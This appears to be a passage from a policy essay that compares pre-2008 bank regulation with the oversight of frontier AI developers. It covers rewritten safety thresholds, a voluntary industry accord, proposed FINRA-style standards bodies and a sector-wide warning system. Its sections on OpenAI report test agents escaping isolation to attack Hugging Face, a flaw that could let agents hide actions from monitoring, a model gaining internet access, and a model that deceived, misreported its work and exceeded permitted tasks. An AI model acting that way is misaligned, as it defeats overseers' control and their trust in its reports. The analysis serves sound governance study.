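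No test that developers now use could prove that. If officials describe a review this way, the public may well take a completed review as proof. But Hassett was speaking about a plan, and the order that followed in June created only a voluntary arrangement. The parallel is plausible but has not yet been observed. An example would be a developer or official citing such a review to dismiss a risk that the reviewers had not examined.

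### Thresholds that the developer can rewrite

Banks used conduits to exploit a capital rule that regulators had written. An AI developer can act more directly by revising its own rule. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research several times while its models were approaching it.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
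| March 2025 | It splits this into automating entry-level research and causing dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | It describes acceleration as fitting two years of past progress into one |
| April 2026 | It specifies that this means progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | It specifies that the threshold is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI accounts for much of it |

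Doubling the rate of progress is a much more demanding standard than doubling researchers' productivity, because more productive researchers may still have to wait for computing power or for experiments to finish. If a year's work normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9, two years' progress in one year would multiply it by 81.

The April clarification therefore made a difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a METR study in which users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such estimates are unreliable, and these came from informal polls and interviews. Even if they were several times too high, the company would have passed a threshold based on productivity.

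The July clarification could also matter. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI, and AI brings it back to the old rate, then AI has doubled the speed of progress, but Anthropic would not regard the threshold as met. It reasoned that AI might simply continue to offset the slowdown, whereas the threshold was meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating.

This is a sensible reason, and both clarifications may well describe the danger better than the earlier wording. A bank might have said the same about a new assumption in its risk model. But Anthropic's revisions differ from Silicon Valley Bank's in an important way, because the bank's managers did not give their board adequate information about risk, while Anthropic publishes each change with an explanation, and outsiders can object.

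Even the final definition leaves room for argument. METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when newer unreleased models were included. A developer that counted only its released models would seem further from the threshold than it was.

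Developers have also changed which risks their rules cover. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not increase (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). In August 2026 it announced another rewrite after finding that Astra might reach the company's top cyber threshold (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and that rewrite could loosen or tighten the rules.

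Critics disagree about how much such changes matter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so people should read it as a plan rather than a set of commitments. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow. The two views are compatible. If a promise was never going to bind the company, dropping it makes the company no more dangerous and removes a false source of reassurance.

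Developers have revised thresholds as their models approached them, but the claim that they do so to avoid the consequences is speculative. Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is some evidence that it did not act for that reason. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. A company trying to avoid the threshold could have relied on that assessment and waited.

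However, Anthropic made the announcement in a share prospectus, where leaving out a known risk can have legal consequences. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly. If so, a threshold can fail without anyone gaming it, because the developer may not realise until later that it has crossed it.

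## The argument that frontier AI developers are in a different position

Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July without needing anyone's permission. Banks could work around the Basel rules, but only regulators could change them. On one view, this difference matters more than the similarities between banks and AI developers. Outside rules for developers barely exist, so on this view the present danger is too little outside constraint, not too much reliance on rules.

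### New rules and no single ratio

By 2006 the Basel rules were 18 years old, and FSA staff regularly met the managers of large British banks. The laws that bind AI developers are new, and they mostly leave the companies to define which abilities are dangerous. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, sets its own thresholds, and in an April 2026 update it added a new kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in certain domains.

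American officials improvised their regulation of frontier AI for much of 2026. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, as *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts. In August the government met the largest developers to clarify how it would regulate their models, but it kept the rulebook private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

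The rules are too unsettled to reassure a company's directors much. Managers who have just had to switch off a product are unlikely to assume that officials have the risks under control. Outsiders are easier to mislead, because they may know that the government has reviewed a model but not what the reviewers looked for.

The banking record weakens this argument, however. UBS is the clearest case of managers trusting compliance, and they trusted the bank's own limits and checks far more than any regulator's. A developer's staff could trust their own thresholds in the same way, perhaps more easily, since they presumably thought the thresholds sensible when they wrote them.

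Frontier AI developers also have no equivalent of the tier 1 ratio that RBS could point investors to. No accepted formula combines a model's knowledge of biology, its tendency to deceive and the strength of its filters into one figure that a board can compare with a minimum, so directors have to read an argument about the risk or ask someone about it. In Turner's account, bank boards ignored other warnings because a number reassured them. Without such a number, AI developers' boards lack the easiest way to make the same mistake.

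But the argument usually ends in a finding, such as that a model has not crossed a threshold, and a busy director may read only that. The finding is in one respect less informative than a capital ratio, because she can see a ratio fall, whereas a model far below the threshold and one just short of it both count as "not crossed".

### Who gains from warnings about box-ticking

A company that wants no rules can say that rules would distract its staff from real safety work. This complaint may be correct even though it serves the company's interests. For example, Jeremy Newell's criticism of bank examiners suited the large banks that his institute represented, but part of it fits what happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

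The heads of the leading AI developers have mostly asked for more outside scrutiny. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted independent testing of frontier models before release. All three also proposed bodies that could certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems. This is good evidence that they don't want to be free of all constraint, though they may want rules that suit them.

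Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Self-interest can therefore explain why a company calls for rules as well as why it complains about them. We can't tell from a company's motive whether a particular rule would improve anyone's judgment of risk.

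### Competition and Anthropic's dropped promise

The case for outside constraint is stronger when it rests on competition. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that a company which invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. It cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The article also says that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time testing models before release.

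Suppose two developers can each spend three more months testing a model before releasing it. If both release now, each earns $10bn. If both wait, each earns $9bn. If only one waits, it earns $6bn and its rival earns $13bn. An accident at either company would hurt both, so each company's extra testing is also worth $1bn to itself and $1bn to its rival. The table shows what one company gains in each case.

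| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $11bn | $7bn |
| Company releases now | $14bn | $10bn |

Suppose two frontier AI developers are each deciding whether to release a model now or spend three months testing it first. Each does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both waited than if both released now. The problem is that they can't bind each other, not that either has misjudged the danger or been reassured by following a procedure. A law requiring three months of testing would solve that problem, even if some of the testing became box-ticking.

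If competition explains Anthropic's decision, Anthropic looks more like the boards Walker described, which may have borrowed up to the regulator's limit because the returns justified the risk. The decision would then show neither judgment beyond the rules nor misplaced trust in a procedure. But Anthropic's explanation also suits Anthropic, since it shifts blame to other companies. And competition doesn't always determine what developers do. OpenAI, for example, gave up a planned release seven months later.

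### OpenAI's incidents and pauses

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that the agents were supposed to be isolated. Of the year's events, this is the closest to a case of misplaced trust in a procedure, because whoever approved the test must have relied on the isolation to some extent.

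That does not make it a case of substitution. Engineers can inspect a barrier carefully and still miss a flaw, just as a careful lender can misjudge a borrower. To blame the procedure, we would need evidence that staff watched the agents less closely because they believed the barrier would hold.

OpenAI's later discoveries make this somewhat more likely. After July it reviewed what its models had done and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Closer monitoring would probably have revealed some of these cases earlier. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, in which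 case a lack of alarms would have given staff little reason to feel safe. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI showed more judgment in its response. In August it paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Besides correcting the error, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws.

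This was a search for dangers that existing checks had missed, which the risk staff at UBS failed to carry out. It was also rather late, since containment had already failed in July. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The repairs may have been quick or the company may have been impatient, and we can't tell which from the length of the pause alone.

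OpenAI's clearest use of judgment came at the end of September, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

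No regulator had ordered OpenAI to hold the model back. California requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, which may have given OpenAI a legal reason for caution, but Jain described the decision as a trade-off and did not mention a legal duty. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and another incident would have been embarrassing after the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, staff looked at what the model did, judged it unsatisfactory and gave up a planned product.

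The decision was about public release, where Jain said OpenAI's bar was particularly high. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and the model that reached the internet in September was a research model, so a strict standard for release would not have prevented either incident.

### An accord to check the controls

Several recent proposals would constrain AI developers with institutions that resemble those in finance. The one that has gone furthest is close to the three lines model. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

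- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team confirms that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

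The British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. The accord could do the same, because only the first layer deals directly with the models. Suppose a control stops agents from reaching 500 dangerous websites. The internal team confirms that it blocks all 500, the auditor tests 50 and gets the same result, and the directors read two reports of no problems. An agent might still be able to reach the internet by a route the control wasn't designed to block, and all of these people could do their jobs properly without discovering it.

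The signatories also promised more assurance than such checks can provide. According to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, they declared that the four layers would give companies, customers and the public confidence that the technology itself was operating as intended. This is very close to substituting compliance for risk judgment, because it treats working controls as evidence of a safe model. A good auditor might also ask whether the controls were adequate, but the accord's wording doesn't require it.

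It also does little to address worries about weak constraint, because it has no enforcement mechanism. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories accepted that legislators might later turn the four layers into law. That would make the checks compulsory, but an auditor could still examine only whether the controls worked as designed.

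### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In July, Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* had proposed a more demanding check, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation of American securities brokers that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

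Under his plan, developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once its methods had proved reliable, a model would have to pass the review before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write tests that developers had never seen.

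Tests that a model has not seen matter because a developer can train it to pass familiar ones. Suppose a model refuses 198 of 200 dangerous requests from its training, but only 160 of 200 new ones. Its failure rate is 1% on the familiar test and 20% on the new one. A body that used only the familiar test would greatly understate the danger, much as a supervisor did when it relied on a bank's own loss estimates from a boom.

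Even a good set of hidden tests can't reveal a danger that none of them covers. Making a pass compulsory would also create an official approval of the kind that Northern Rock and RBS advertised to investors. Hassabis wrote that designation as a "Frontier Lab" would carry significant prestige. A company would earn it by building a model that met the body's capability benchmarks, but customers might mistake it for a safety award. This resembles the "regulatory badging" that Andrew Lilico warned the Treasury Committee about in 2009.

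The body could address competition directly by coordinating a slowdown among the leading developers, which would make both companies in the earlier example wait. This power doesn't depend on anyone believing that a certificate proves a model safe.

Mark Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA-style body for AI in April, later added detail to the plan. He thought that without pressure, the body's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. He therefore proposed letting the supervising agency demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Under his plan, independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three, similar to FINRA's split of 12 to 10.

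Thomas would also require safety evaluations for models that developers use only internally, which Hassabis's plan for testing before release would not clearly cover. He wanted the body to pay roughly $1m a year to attract skilled engineers. They would help it judge the tests it ran, but hiring them might take people from developers' own safety teams. He also suggested that safety officers who sign off on evaluations could need a licence. The risk of losing it would give officers a reason to investigate models properly, but also an equally good reason to compile records mainly to protect themselves.

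Hassabis said in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. Within days of his essay, news came out that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The accord signed in September left companies to choose their own auditors.

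### Capital and stress tests for AI models

A capital rule for AI would require developers to hold money in proportion to the danger of their models. Suppose a company that earns $20bn a year has to hold 30% of that ($6bn) against a model whose reasoning nobody can check, or 5% ($1bn) if outside testers have examined the model thoroughly. If capital costs the company 5 percentage points a year more than other funding, moving to the lower requirement saves it $250m a year.

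The company could earn that saving by making its model easier to inspect. It could also argue for a lower-risk classification, or redesign the model to fit the definition without making it less dangerous, as banks did with conduits. Regulators would find the percentages hard to set, because they have decades of data on loan losses but none on catastrophes caused by AI. Capital also helps only with harms that money can repair, so the $6bn might compensate businesses for a cyberattack but couldn't undo a pandemic.

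A capital rule for AI developers would therefore lead boards and investors to substitute compliance for risk judgment, as they did with banks. It would give them a single ratio for AI risk, which they now lack, but that ratio would be less reliable than the one that misled them about banks.

This danger is smaller for stress tests if regulators keep changing them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee American mortgages, passed their regulator's stress test before the 2008 crisis and then needed about $190bn of public money. The companies knew how the test worked, and the regulator had left important estimates in it unchanged for years. An AI regulator could require every developer to show what would happen if thieves stole a model or its agents escaped monitoring, even if managers thought these events implausible. OpenAI's exercise in September tested something similar at one company.

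### A warning system for the whole sector

A supervisor who examines one developer at a time may miss a danger building up at several, as bank supervisors did before 2008. A way around one model's safeguards may work on other companies' models too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a system to catch such dangers in models that developers use internally.

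In the first part of the system, company testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities or security failures to a public coordinator. The coordinator would rank the reports by severity and send them to expert groups independent of the company, with plans ready for tasks such as cutting off a model's network access. This addresses the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors noticed the danger but were slow to act. The risk of substitution is low because a report starts an investigation and doesn't certify that anything is safe.

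The second part sets safety requirements from three measures, roughly as risk-weighted assets determine a bank's capital. The first measure estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the effective amount of calculation used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems.

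Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, gives it an autonomy score of 0.8 and isolates it, so that its reach is only 0.01. Multiplying these gives the model a score of 8 × 10²⁴. If the isolation fails and the model's reach is actually 0.5, the correct score is 4 × 10²⁶, or 50 times as high. Mehta proposed a minimum reach for the most capable models to address this problem, but if that minimum were 0.05, the developer would still have understated the score tenfold. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the problem, since the measure would be most reassuring for models that staff believed they had isolated.

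Mehta defended the comparison with risk-weighted assets by writing that such assets are only estimates but have "proven operationally useful". Haldane and Madouros's results are less favorable to risk weighting, at least for the largest banks.

Unlike value at risk, which fell in calm markets, Mehta's requirements would tighten when AI abilities were advancing quickly across the sector. A single dangerous test result could also tighten them immediately. The plan begins as a voluntary pilot because the American agencies it names have no power to make developers report incidents or to enforce the requirements.

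The second measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. The score could mislead people if models recognise the tests. The third counts the hours experts spend trying to break a model's safeguards. It multiplies each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access, so an hour from an outsider who can only send the model questions counts for less than an hour from one who can inspect its inner workings. Mehta acknowledged that a heavily tested model isn't necessarily safer.

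Suppose a developer needs 600 more weighted hours. It could give fully independent testers complete access for 600 hours. If its own staff have an independence weight of 0.3, it could instead have them work for 2,000 hours. Staff could spend that time repeating attacks they already know the model will resist. Mehta proposed a discount for repeated work, but to apply it, someone would have to read what the testers did and judge whether any of it was new.
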